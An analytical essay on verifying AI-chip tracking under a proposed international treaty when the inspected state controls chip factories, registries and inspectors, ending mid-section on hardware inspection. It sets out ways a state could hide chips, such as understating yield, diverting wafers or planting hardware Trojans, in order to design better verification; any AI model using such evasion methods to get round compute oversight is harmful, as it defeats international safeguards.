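# Tracking AI chips when the state being inspected controls the manufacturer, the registry or the inspectors

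## How anti-counterfeiting works and whom it assumes to be honest

Companies train and run large AI systems on specialised processors called AI chips. The most advanced chips are expensive, few factories can make them, and a large training run needs thousands of them. Several proposals for an international AI treaty therefore rely on chip tracking, in which the parties would record how many chips exist, where each one is and what happens to it. Many of the tools for this already exist in ordinary trade, where manufacturers and buyers use serial numbers, hard-to-copy marks, databases and laboratory tests to keep out counterfeit goods.

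In trade, the likely cheat is a counterfeiter outside the system who tries to get something into it. Under a treaty, the likely cheat is the host state, meaning the state whose chips, factories and data centres are under inspection. The inspecting party, which may be another state or an international body, checks the host state's compliance. Unlike a counterfeiter, a host state can give orders to the firms on its territory (especially chip factories, but also data centres), issue identifiers and edit the databases that list them, and put pressure on the people who carry out the checks. Any state with chip factories, chip firms or data centres may become a host state. In a treaty between the United States and China, each would be the host state for half of the inspections and the inspecting party for the other half.

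### One component, from maker to report

The US Department of Defense (DoD) has written rules for most of a processor's journey into one of its radar sets. The maker first gives the processor an identifier, a number or code that should belong to one item only. The Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; Unique Item Identification and Valuation* (2005) confirmed that any item delivered to DoD at a value of $5,000 or more had to carry one. Uniqueness depends on an issuing agency giving each company a code that no other company has, and on the company never repeating the serial numbers it adds to that code. The definitions in DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46*, in effect since February 2026, make the company itself responsible for not repeating them.

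A tag ties the physical item to its identifier. It can be a printed mark, a small device or a measured pattern in the item's surface. Enrolment is when someone first records the identifier, or the pattern or key that goes with it, and every later check compares the item with that original record.

The record is kept in a registry, a database that lists each identifier with (in the treaty case) the chip's owner, location and status. DoD's version is the Item Unique Identification (IUID) Registry, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) describes as the "master data source" for property that the government furnishes to contractors. People settle disagreements about such an item by checking the registry, which works as long as nobody with access has a reason to falsify the record.

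The DoD purchasing clause *Sources of Electronic Parts* (2023) sets out where a contractor may buy parts. It must first try the original manufacturer, suppliers the manufacturer has authorised, or suppliers who get the part exclusively from those two. If the part is out of production and none of these sources has it in stock, the contractor may use a supplier it has vetted itself, but is then responsible for the part's authenticity. If it has to buy anywhere else, it must notify the contracting officer and inspect, test and authenticate the part. A contractor that is neither the manufacturer nor an authorised supplier must also have a way to track each part from the original manufacturer to the government's acceptance of the product. It has to test the part only if it cannot track it this way.

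Testing is a substitute for missing paperwork. A part with an unbroken paper trail back to its maker counts as authentic, and nobody has to open the package to check. The trail stops at the original manufacturer, which is exempt from the tracking duty. Contractors also don't have to pass the clause down to a subcontractor that is the original manufacturer.

This is sensible for a buyer, since a company can hardly counterfeit its own product. The companion clause, *Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), accordingly defines a counterfeit as an unlawful or unauthorised copy, substitute or alteration that someone knowingly passes off as coming from the original manufacturer or an authorised source. The definition covers used parts sold as new and parts with false serial numbers or date codes, but not a chip that the real manufacturer builds on its real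 production line and tells nobody about.

If a check turns up a suspect part, the contractor must quarantine it and report it to the contracting officer and the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program. Other contractors must screen the program's reports to avoid buying the same goods. The contractor that found the part may not return it to the seller until someone has established that it is authentic. A contractor without an acceptable detection system risks losing approval for its purchasing system, and DoD may withhold payments.

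Industry standards assume the same kind of cheat. The best known in aerospace is AS5553, which the engineering standards body SAE International first published as *Counterfeit Electronic Parts; Avoidance, Detection, Mitigation, and Disposition* (2009). An announcement in the trade magazine Quality Digest described a village whose residents strip old circuit boards, clean the components, re-mark them and sell them as new. According to the announcement, buyers end up with such parts when the original maker has stopped production and they turn to brokers, who have to rely on their suppliers' word. The current revision, *Counterfeit Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical (EEE) Parts; Avoidance, Detection, Mitigation, and Disposition* (2025), is still for organisations that buy parts and build them into equipment.

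### What a treaty would ask of the same tools

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public draft of a chip-tracking treaty. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, wrote it. The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary arithmetic steps of training) and would approve and monitor runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

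To make those limits checkable, the draft regulates the hardware. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. Any set of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, is a "covered chip cluster" and must be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. The authors calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>.

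Each state would first submit a register of its existing clusters within 120 days, then renew it at least every 90 days. The register lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, the connections between them, and serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available". Officials can compare it with sales records from chip and server makers, and foreign inspectors can spot-check samples of those records. The sales records have gaps, as Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They also come from companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, each under the jurisdiction of a possible host state. Yet the scheme depends more on these records when clusters are smaller. Scher and colleagues rate supply-chain tracking as very useful to foreign verifiers for clusters of every size from 100,000 chips down to 16, but they rate satellites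 as only somewhat useful at 1,000 chips and not useful at 100.

New chips would be monitored from fabrication through testing, packaging, assembly and sale, until they are installed in a declared cluster. Production stops where tracking is not feasible. Moving any chip requires 14 days' notice and approval from the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's inspectorate, whose staff may watch the transfer. Verification at the monitored sites is continuous and can include resident inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction, so an owner cannot take a chip off the register just by reporting a fault. Salvaging components from a broken chip also requires permission.

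An accountable chip is one that the treaty requires a state to declare and track. An undeclared chip is a working accountable chip that nobody ever entered in the treaty's records. The draft treaty allows a few older chips, in sets of fewer than 16, to stay outside declared facilities. Finding one of these chips unregistered is therefore weak evidence of a violation, much weaker than finding a newly made chip with no record.

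The United States and China would also be the first members of the Executive Council, which approves challenge inspections (visits to suspected sites) and takes proactive decisions only by consensus. The most likely host states would therefore govern the system as well. Scher and colleagues concede that consolidating chips at declared sites may not give enough assurance if a country could "purposefully undermine its own domestic centralization efforts". For that case, they turn to challenge inspections and intelligence, including national technical means (a state's own sources, such as satellites, for checking on another state).

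### Seven assumptions

Commercial anti-counterfeiting depends on a number of things that its designers seldom had to spell out, because in trade they are mostly true.

| Assumption | Why it usually holds in trade | State power that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The maker wants a record of its output | Recorded goods are the ones it can sell and stand behind | Command over firms: a factory keeps part of its output off the books |
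| 2. Each identifier goes to one item only | A repeated number spoils the maker's own warranty records | Command over firms, or over the office that issues numbers: two chips share one identifier |
| 3. The registry keeper is honest | The keeper gains nothing from a false entry | Control of the records: officials add, alter or delete entries |
| 4. The checker reports truthfully | A laboratory lives on its reputation, and a contractor has a duty to report | Pressure on inspectors: the state threatens, rewards or obstructs them |
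| 5. The holder wants to know if an item is false | The holder paid for a genuine one | Command over firms: the data centre and the factory serve the same government |
| 6. Fakes differ physically from genuine goods | The counterfeiter has no access to the maker's production line | Command over firms: undeclared chips come off the genuine line |
| 7. Cheating must pay, so raising its cost deters it | The counterfeiter lives on the margin | Any of the three powers, with public money behind it: the state accepts a financial loss for a strategic gain |

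The host state's command over firms does the most harm to tracking, and it does so before there is any record to check. Outside monitors at the factory could help with the first assumption, but they would have to deal with yield, the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work, which the factory knows better than they do. Tags that the host state cannot copy help with the second. A countersignature, which is a second party's digital signature fixing what a record said when it was signed, helps with the third by making later changes visible. None of these repairs can replace another. If the factory never enrolls a chip, the registry will have no entry for it, even if every tag is flawless and every entry is countersigned.

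The sixth assumption matters especially for laboratory work, because examiners look for signs of earlier use or inferior manufacture, and an undeclared chip from the genuine line has neither. Electronic checks have a related problem. In a challenge-and-response test, a chip proves that it holds a secret by answering a fresh question without revealing the secret. If the host state's own factory installs the secrets, a correct answer shows only that the factory equipped the chip to pass, not that anyone declared it.

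A thousand H100s cost about $31 million at the 2025 price, and Scher and colleagues calculate that that many chips could reach the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in under twelve days. A safeguard that doubled the cost would ruin a dealer in re-marked components, but a defence ministry would hardly notice it. States do weigh the chance of exposure and how other states would respond, so a safeguard that makes discovery more likely can deter a government even where one that makes cheating more expensive cannot.

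### When the holder does not mind

Of the seven, ordinary anti-counterfeiting depends most on the holder's wish to know whether the part is genuine. A contractor with a fake processor has lost money, and under the DoD clause it may be unable to charge the government for the part or for the rework. It therefore has good reason to compare the markings with the maker's records and to complain. Even a careless contractor may find out when the part fails. Holders thus serve as a large force of inspectors who work at their own expense and already have the goods.

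Suppose instead that a ministry orders a factory to make 2,000 chips beyond the declared number and send them to a data centre run by a state-owned company. The chips are of full quality, and the operator knows where they came from and wanted them for that reason. The operator has lost nothing. The injured party is the inspecting party, which does not have the chips, does not know where they are and has no right to enter the data centre until a treaty procedure provides one.

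An absence of complaints is therefore weaker evidence here than in trade. In trade, if many buyers check and few report fakes, that is some evidence that fakes are rare, since each fake had a fair chance of being reported. Where the maker and holder are on the same side, the chance of a report is close to zero whether or not undeclared chips exist, so a year without reports should leave the inspecting party's estimate roughly unchanged.

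Reading a chip's tag or looking up its registry entry settles whether the chip is the one its identifier belongs to. The inspecting party also needs to know whether there are chips it has not been shown, and better tag readers do not help with that.

The assumption still holds in some cases. Chips cross borders, and a foreign data centre has little reason to shield another state's factory. A private operator inside the host state may prefer to stay within the rules, particularly if it fears that smuggled chips could get it into trouble. Employees can also act against their employers' wishes. Scher and colleagues put some weight on whistleblowers, since even a carefully compartmentalised state project needs many staff. A treaty could also give holders a practical reason to care about a chip's status by making the chip useless without a secret key that authenticates or activates it and is kept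 abroad, out of the host state's reach.

### Attacking single chips or the whole production run

A government could also declare its chips and then tamper with the safeguards inside them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts the adversaries of such safeguards into three tiers. Commercial actors want to escape licence costs or reporting duties, and mostly attack firmware and licensing logic. Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions can also mount physical attacks, but only on selected chips. Nation states have specialised laboratories that can open a chip, probe it, edit its circuits or reverse-engineer it entirely.

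Ansari judges that laboratory attacks on individual chips "do not scale", because editing or probing thousands of them would be impractical even for a very capable actor. The more serious threat from a state is a supply-chain compromise, in which someone inserts a hidden weakness during design, fabrication or packaging and every chip in the production run inherits it.

If altering one chip costs *c*, altering *n* chips costs *nc*, while changing the design costs a fixed sum *F* however many chips the factory makes. Once *n* exceeds *F*/*c*, it is cheaper to cheat by changing the design. For an outsider, *F* includes the cost of infiltrating the manufacturer. A host state that can simply instruct the manufacturer avoids that cost, so changing the design becomes the cheaper option at a smaller number of chips.

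Ansari puts no figures on either cost, and how reassuring the claim about single chips is depends on the compute limit a treaty sets. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100 H100s could reach the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in about 117 days, and a laboratory that cannot process thousands of chips might well manage a hundred. Scher and colleagues set that limit below the level at which they expect danger, so a state could violate it with a hundred doctored chips and still be well short of a catastrophe. A more ambitious covert project would need more chips, which would push the state back towards tampering at the factory.

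A host state may also not need anything as elaborate as a hidden weakness. Such a weakness helps to fool a check on a chip that the inspecting party can see. The state can instead order a factory to make chips that are never presented for checking, which requires no laboratory or clever engineering.

Ansari concludes that designers should aim for hardware that shows evidence of tampering, since tamper-proof hardware is out of reach. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency's verification of nuclear material. For the two lower tiers, getting round the safeguards should cost more than complying. For states, an attack should leave traces that inspection, cross-section analysis of chips or inconsistencies in the registry would later reveal. When the host state is the adversary, it may control something that each of these methods needs. Inspection needs inspectors whom the state has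 not influenced. Cross-section analysis needs a chip to cut open and a trustworthy reference to compare it with. A registry shows an inconsistency only if the host state cannot edit both of the conflicting entries.

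## Undeclared chips from a factory the state controls

A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit onto a silicon wafer, tests them and sends the working ones for packaging. The host state could tell the factory to leave one working chip in ten out of the treaty's records. The unrecorded chips would have the same design as the declared ones, would have gone through the same machines and might have sat next to them on the wafer.

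No authenticity test will detect undeclared chips, because they are genuine chips that are simply missing from the registry. An inspector would have to obtain a chip to discover that it is unregistered, and the host state can keep it somewhere inspectors never go. Requiring an activation key held abroad would make the chip less useful to the host state but no easier to find.

Inspectors therefore have to establish how many chips the factory made before they can trace them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips and their supply chain over searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make AI chips and partly because developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites. Inspectors would locate the chips at some starting point, for instance by monitoring the factories, and then keep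 track of the chips from there.

### Accounting for a factory's output

A factory's monthly output depends on three numbers:

working chips = wafers started × chips per wafer × yield

Blank wafers arrive in boxes that inspectors can count, and anyone can count the chips on a finished wafer. Yield, the share of chips that work, is harder for an outsider to determine. It depends on stray particles, how well the engineers have tuned the machines and how long the factory has been making the product. Companies measure yield by testing every chip, and they usually keep the result secret.

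In an illustrative example, a factory starts 5,000 wafers a month, each with 60 chips, roughly what a standard wafer holds when the chips are close to the maximum size. Half of the chips work, but the factory declares a yield of 45%.

| Per month | True | Declared |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Chips on those wafers | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Yield | 50% | 45% |
| Working chips | 150,000 | 135,000 |
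| Failed chips | 150,000 | 165,000 |

The factory can keep back 15,000 working chips a month, or 180,000 a year, and its records will still be consistent, because the wafer count is correct and 45% is a believable yield for a large chip.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026 with the combined capacity of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, so the average chip has about 0.6 times the capacity of an H100. At that rate, the 180,000 hidden chips would equal about 106,000 H100s. Under the assumptions Scher and colleagues use for their treaty limits, a cluster of that size would reach the prohibited 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under three hours, if its owner could get all the chips to work together efficiently.

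Lying about the number of wafers gives the same result. At a 50% yield, 500 undeclared wafers also contain 15,000 working chips. So inspectors still need to count wafers, even though yield is the harder problem.

### How well inspectors must know the yield

In the example, each percentage point of yield equals 3,000 chips a month. Inspectors who want to keep the possible diversion below 1,000 chips a month need to know the yield to within a third of a point. The draft treaty's limit for a cluster outside a declared facility is 16 chips, or about five thousandths of a point. No yield estimate will be that good, so production accounting can limit how many chips could be diverted undetected but can't rule out small diversions.

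Bad luck would not explain a five-point gap, because if each chip failed independently, a month's output would typically vary by fewer than 300 chips around its average. But the inspectors don't know what the average should be, and it changes as the factory improves.

Inspectors could try to work out the yield from another product. In the simplest model, defects fall evenly over the wafer and any defect ruins a chip, so the yield is *e*<sup>−*AD*</sup>, where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI uses this reasoning to show how much harder large chips are to make. If a phone chip of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70%, an 800-square-millimetre chip with the same density of defects would have a yield of 12%.

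By the same formula, a small chip's yield is a poor check on the yield declared for a large one. Suppose the chips in the example measure 800 square millimetres. A true yield of 50% and a declared yield of 45% then imply defect densities that differ by 15%. On the 137-square-millimetre phone chip, that difference would change the yield only from about 89% to 87%. Inspectors who knew the phone chip's yield to within two points still could not tell the honest factory from the dishonest one.

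Testing a random sample of the wafers is more promising. If yield varies from wafer to wafer with a standard deviation of ten points (again an illustrative figure), a sample of 36 wafers is enough to detect a five-point gap at three standard errors. Detecting a one-point gap takes about 760 wafers, or 15% of the month's production. In practice the samples would need to be larger, because factories process wafers in batches that tend to share faults. The inspectors must also choose the wafers themselves and have some control over the test, because a factory can lower its apparent yield by setting a stricter pass mark.

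Inspectors can also count the scrap. A factory that declares a 45% yield must account for 165,000 failed chips a month, but in the example it has only 150,000. If inspectors count the failures before anyone destroys them, they will find 15,000 missing. The factory could make up the difference with working chips, but it would have to scrap the chips it wanted to keep. It could also add failed chips from another source, so inspectors need to identify and test the scrap as well as count it. Testing also catches working chips that someone has labelled as failures to retrieve from the waste later.

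For this to work, the parties have to agree on what counts as a failed chip. Chip makers routinely switch off the faulty part of a large chip and sell the rest as a lower grade, so a chip that fails one specification may pass another. The draft treaty counts broken chips as working until their destruction is certified, and that rule would suit factory scrap too. But Scher and colleagues leave the definition of an AI chip to an annex, and the rule would need to cover a faulty chip still on its wafer.

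Unfinished wafers make the accounts even harder to check. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC, China's leading contract chip manufacturer, takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into packaged Huawei processors. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC takes about three months on similar processes. At 5,000 wafers a month, a three-month line holds 15,000 unfinished wafers and an eight-month line holds 40,000. A 1% error in the larger stock is 400 wafers, or 12,000 working chips at a 50% yield. Inspectors would need to count every unfinished wafer on the first day and follow each batch to the end, because missing wafers on a slow line can look merely late.

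### Memory and the other things a chip needs

A factory that understates its output still has to make the hidden chips usable. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. They also need advanced packaging to connect the memory to the processor. Article VI of the draft treaty, which deals with chip production, therefore extends the monitoring to HBM factories, and Scher and colleagues suggest watching key inputs such as lithography machines from the start.

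HBM makes a good cross-check because the number of stacks per chip is fixed. The 96-gigabyte version of Huawei's Ascend 950DT has four, according to Epoch AI, so making 180,000 undeclared chips of that type a year would take 720,000 stacks. If the host state buys its memory abroad, the seller's records should show those stacks. Three foreign companies still dominate the market. In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung had 50% and 33% of HBM revenue, and the American company Micron had 18%, according to Popa (2026), *CXMT to start AI memory production*.

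China is replacing these suppliers. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output from the amount of memory available, so its estimate is a kind of production account compiled by an outsider.

| Huawei chip | Estimated units, 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled before US controls or smuggled in 2025 |
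| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

On these figures, Chinese HBM is still too scarce to supply a large hidden programme without anyone noticing. The 720,000 stacks in the example are three-quarters of what Huawei would need for its 240,000 chips with domestic memory. But half of Huawei's output uses no HBM. The 950PR appears to use memory close to the type found in phones. China makes that memory in quantity, and it has so many other uses that counting it would reveal little. Scher and colleagues expected inspectors to recognise AI chips partly by their large HBM capacity, and the 950PR would fail that test. However, its slow memory suits it to only one stage of running a finished model, so a government that wanted hidden chips for training would prefer the HBM versions.

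Old stocks of memory are another gap. Chinese companies had bought about 13 million HBM stacks by the time US export controls took effect, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will have used up its share by the end of 2026. If a tenth of the original stockpile were still unused and undeclared, it could equip about 160,000 more 910C chips, which need eight stacks each. The estimate for smuggled memory is even less certain, because Epoch AI inferred it from unusually high revenue at two distributors and calls it highly speculative.

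China's HBM supply is growing quickly, but its yields are poor. CXMT, China's biggest memory maker, plans to begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type, by the end of 2026 with a yield of only 20% to 30%, Popa reported from Reuters' sources, while SK Hynix gets around 70%. Low yields make a factory's output harder to verify. A one-point error in the yield is about 1.4% of output at a 70% yield, but 4% at 25%. A memory factory that reached 30% and declared 20% could hide a third of its production while staying within the range these sources gave. Epoch AI expects yields to improve and cites estimates that the number of wafers CXMT devotes to HBM will rise from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 in 2028. The host state would then have more memory to divert and could blame the missing output on changing yields.

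The source of Huawei's memory is already unclear. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet and that Huawei was shipping its own, with no source named. Tom's Hardware had earlier described Huawei's memory as a joint development with CXMT. A treaty could require Huawei to name its suppliers. Without that requirement, inspectors have no supplier records to compare with the processor factory's.

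Every working chip has to be packaged, so inspectors at a packaging plant can count finished processors without knowing the yield of the factory that made the silicon. But they have to be sure that no other plant is packaging the rest. China is better placed in packaging than in memory. Epoch AI calls packaging a relative strength, built up over decades of outsourced work at firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, and notes that US export controls don't cover much of the equipment for the newest bonding methods. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists packaging of the kind TSMC does for Nvidia among the technologies to which China's access remains "severely constrained". Both can be true, since China may have the skills and machines before it has the capacity. It is safer for inspectors to assume that China could set up a second packaging line.

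Lithography machines, which project the circuit patterns onto the wafer, are the input that China is furthest from supplying itself. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese equivalents until after 2030. Each machine logs its exposures, and its maker's engineers see the log and the wear on the parts when they service it. Dividing the total exposures by the number each wafer needs gives an estimate of the wafers processed. Chinese factories use older machines and expose the finest layers several times, so inspectors would need the factory's exact recipe to know how many exposures each wafer needs. The method also stops working if the host state services the machines with its own staff. Even at its best, it detects only extra wafers, so it would miss chips that a factory hides by misreporting its yield.

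A host state that controls all of these suppliers can make their accounts agree. It would have to understate memory and processor output in the same proportion, package the surplus somewhere, and keep doing both every month as yields changed. More people would know about the deception, and a process engineer who knew the real yield would be a particularly valuable whistleblower. But the inspecting party can't count on getting testimony, which is a different sort of evidence from a foreign memory company's sales ledger.

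### Estimates from outside, and the United States as host state

Public estimates of Chinese output are far too rough to reveal the missing 180,000 chips, which equal 12% of Huawei's estimated production for 2026. Epoch AI puts Huawei's computing output at just under 4% of Nvidia's, but its range of uncertainty extends to 6%, half as much again. In February, *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) relayed an estimate that just under a million of Nvidia's H200 chips would be more than twice the number of comparable accelerators Chinese factories would make in the year. That implies fewer than half a million, about a third of Epoch AI's count for Huawei alone, though Epoch AI includes many weaker chips. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reported that target for Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, but warned that manufacturing capacity and memory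 might hold it back.

Factory capacity sets only a very loose ceiling on AI chip production. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, with at most 20,000 a month going to Huawei's AI chips in its baseline forecast. The rest goes to phone processors and other products. If SMIC gave all of its advanced capacity to these AI chips, it could make the silicon for tens of millions a year. A host state short of AI chips could therefore divert wafers from a line that inspectors regard as harmless, and accounts that cover only declared AI production would not show the diversion.

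Small errors matter much more when the United States is the host state. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined capacity of 23 million H100s. One per cent of that capacity is 230,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than a quarter of Huawei's output for the year and twice the capacity of the 180,000 chips in the example. A Chinese inspectorate could miss that much even if it knew Nvidia's production to within one per cent, which would be very good accuracy for this kind of accounting.

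The United States has less direct control over its supply chain, because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors and SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's HBM. This helps the cross-checks, since Washington can't simply order a Korean company to falsify its books. But Beijing may not find that very reassuring, because South Korea and the Netherlands are American allies. It is also unclear who would let inspectors into TSMC's factories. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a model. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it admits the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement that includes the United States. China would have to accept a similar arrangement for chips.

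### The missile plants at Votkinsk and Magna

The closest precedent for keeping foreign inspectors at a state's own factory is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty (U.S. State Department, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, 1987) required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres within three years. Each side also kept inspectors permanently at one of the other's plants. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) records that the American inspectors were at the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant in Russia, which had made the SS-20 missile. The Soviet inspectors were at Hercules Plant #1 in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

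Neither country had ever accepted round-the-clock inspection of its arms plants before, according to a history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists. The inspectors stayed at the gates and the perimeter. According to Scher and colleagues, they could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile, and in some cases X-ray it, but they could not enter the vehicles or the plants.

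The X-rays at Votkinsk were necessary because the plant also made an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The American machine, CargoScan, X-rayed departing railcars to confirm that the missile inside was the permitted kind. The Moscow Times (2015) reported that CargoScan was the only part of the verification system to fall behind schedule, because the machine was complex and the two sides were slow to agree on the details of its use. Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty cited the delay as proof that nobody could verify such a peace.

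Other disagreements went from the site to the two governments and then to the treaty's Special Verification Commission in Geneva. In December 1989, about a year and a half after the treaty took effect, the two sides signed an agreement that "clarified, altered, and authorized" the equipment and procedures at both plants, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history. Reciprocity made the talks harder, because the Americans would have to accept at Magna whatever they asked for at Votkinsk. It also gave each side a reason to moderate its demands and let the other's inspectors work. The monitoring ran until the inspection rights expired on 31 May 2001.

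So a rival power can post inspectors at a sensitive plant for thirteen years, but those inspectors had a much easier task than counting chips. An SS-20 missile fills a railcar, so they could ignore any vehicle too small to hold one. In the production example, a month's 15,000 hidden chips would weigh about 22 kilograms before packaging and take up less than ten litres. Weighing lorries would not reveal them, so inspectors would have to control everything that leaves the building, including parcels and bags.

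The INF inspectors were also looking for a banned missile, so a single SS-20 at the gate would have proved a violation. Under the draft treaty, a chip factory legally sends out accountable chips every day. The violation would be a difference between the number of chips that leave and the number the factory declares, which inspectors can't detect from one shipment. To find it, they need the wafer counts, test results and scrap, all of which are inside the plant, where INF inspectors could not go.

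Scher and colleagues accept that chips are harder, because you can't tell what a chip does by looking at it, and they leave the monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written yet. They take some encouragement from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which publishes guidelines for designing nuclear plants that are easy to inspect. A new chip factory could similarly have one exit for wafers and a sealed store for scrap. Existing factories, in China and elsewhere, weren't designed for inspection.

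### Secret factories and declared ones

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and asked where enforcement would fail first. They work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival. In their scheme, an agreement has to prevent misuse of monitored chips, bring all new chips under monitoring and find existing chips that are hidden.

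Koopmanschap and Barten think frontier AI chips can't be made in secret today because the factories are too large and complex to build covertly, and they expect this to remain true for some years. Few companies make the processors, the memory or the lithography machines, so inspectors know where to go. If AI developers come to need less computing power for dangerous systems, simpler and smaller factories could become a threat. Even those would be easier to spot than the data centres that could do harm with the same amount of computing, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first.

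This seems right about secret factories, and the 2026 figures support it. China has put great effort into making AI chips in the open, with full state support, and still depends on foreign memory and lithography. It could hardly build a second, hidden supply chain. But a government that wants undeclared chips can skim them from a declared factory, where the machines are legal and the workers have a legitimate reason to be there.

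Koopmanschap and Barten leave this case out. They assume that each state implements the measures properly, and they list as a limitation that they don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Much of their conclusion depends on that assumption. They argue that if all new chips are monitored, inspectors need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement begins. But with a skimming rate like the one in the example, the hidden stock would grow by 180,000 chips a year, and inspectors would have to keep searching. They also think the search becomes unworkable as sites get smaller, since satellites and power records stop being reliable below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A state with a steady supply of new chips could fill many sites of that size.

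How worrying this is depends on how many chips the factory diverts. To divert tens of thousands a year, enough for a serious covert project, a large factory has to misstate its yield by whole percentage points. Inspectors would have a good chance of detecting that if they could take their own wafer samples and count scrap, but very little chance if they were kept at the gate.

### Stopping production that inspectors cannot track

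If none of this works, Article VI requires production of AI chips to stop until the treaty's inspectorate declares that acceptable tracking is in place. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on the same rule in their worst case, and consider it practical because only a handful of factories, packaging plants and memory makers would have to stop.

A halt in production is easier to verify than a factory's yield. Inspectors can seal the lithography machines, and if the line processes no wafers, they don't need to know its yield. A cheating state can also no longer use legal production as cover. The host state may refuse to stop, but its refusal would be visible, whereas a false yield might stay hidden for years.

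The rule is hard to apply because SMIC's advanced factories make phone processors on the same lines as AI chips. If the rule stops the entire line, it also halts a large part of the host state's electronics industry, and governments will resist invoking it. If it stops only the AI chips, the machines keep running and inspectors have to check that every wafer carries a permitted design. Scher and colleagues think current AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips. They also consider banning all new AI chips as a last resort, if monitoring and preventing smuggling both prove infeasible, and concede that this too would require some factory monitoring. Checking for a forbidden product is still simpler than auditing a yield, because one AI chip on a wafer would prove a violation.

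The draft also has a milder option, which would let the Executive Council cap annual production, mainly so that no state can stockpile chips and then leave the treaty. A cap would also limit skimming, since the number of chips that a false yield can hide is proportional to the number of wafers. At 1,000 wafers a month instead of 5,000, the same five-point understatement of yield would hide 3,000 chips a month. The cap has to apply to wafers rather than working chips, because a factory that understated its yield could start more wafers to reach a chip quota and would then hide more chips.

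The text doesn't say how large an unexplained gap the inspectorate should tolerate before declaring tracking infeasible. Without a number, each shortfall would start an argument about whether the factory had a bad month, and the host state would have better data than the inspectorate. A threshold agreed in advance, say one per cent of the chips on the wafers started, would still allow 3,000 missing chips a month in the example. A stricter threshold would stop honest factories too often, particularly new ones with erratic yields. The council acts by consensus, so the United States and China would both have to agree to any threshold, which would apply to both countries' factories.

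## Checking chips made by a factory nobody else trusts

Even with an accurate count of a factory's output, inspectors would not know whether the chips match their declared design. A host state that controls the factory could change the circuit that reports a chip's identifier so that inspectors read a false one. It could also understate a chip's speed. If it declared chips as fast as an H100 to be half that fast, a set of 32 would appear to stay within the draft treaty's 16-H100 limit for chips outside declared facilities, and the national total would also be too low.

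Engineers call a malicious change to a circuit a hardware Trojan. In *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains*, a 2023 study for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues noted that nobody had reported one in the wild. The evidence that Trojans are possible comes from laboratories.

Counterfeit examiners often photograph and measure a suspect chip and a reference chip they believe is genuine, then look for differences. But if the factory altered the whole production run, both chips will have the same alteration and will match. More reference chips from that factory won't help. Running test programs on the chip is not much better, because a hidden circuit can stay inactive until it receives an input that testers are very unlikely to try. Inspectors therefore have to compare the chip with its design.

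### Taking a chip apart layer by layer

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, outline how a state could check hardware from a supplier it doesn't trust. Applied to a chip treaty, the procedure would go roughly like this:

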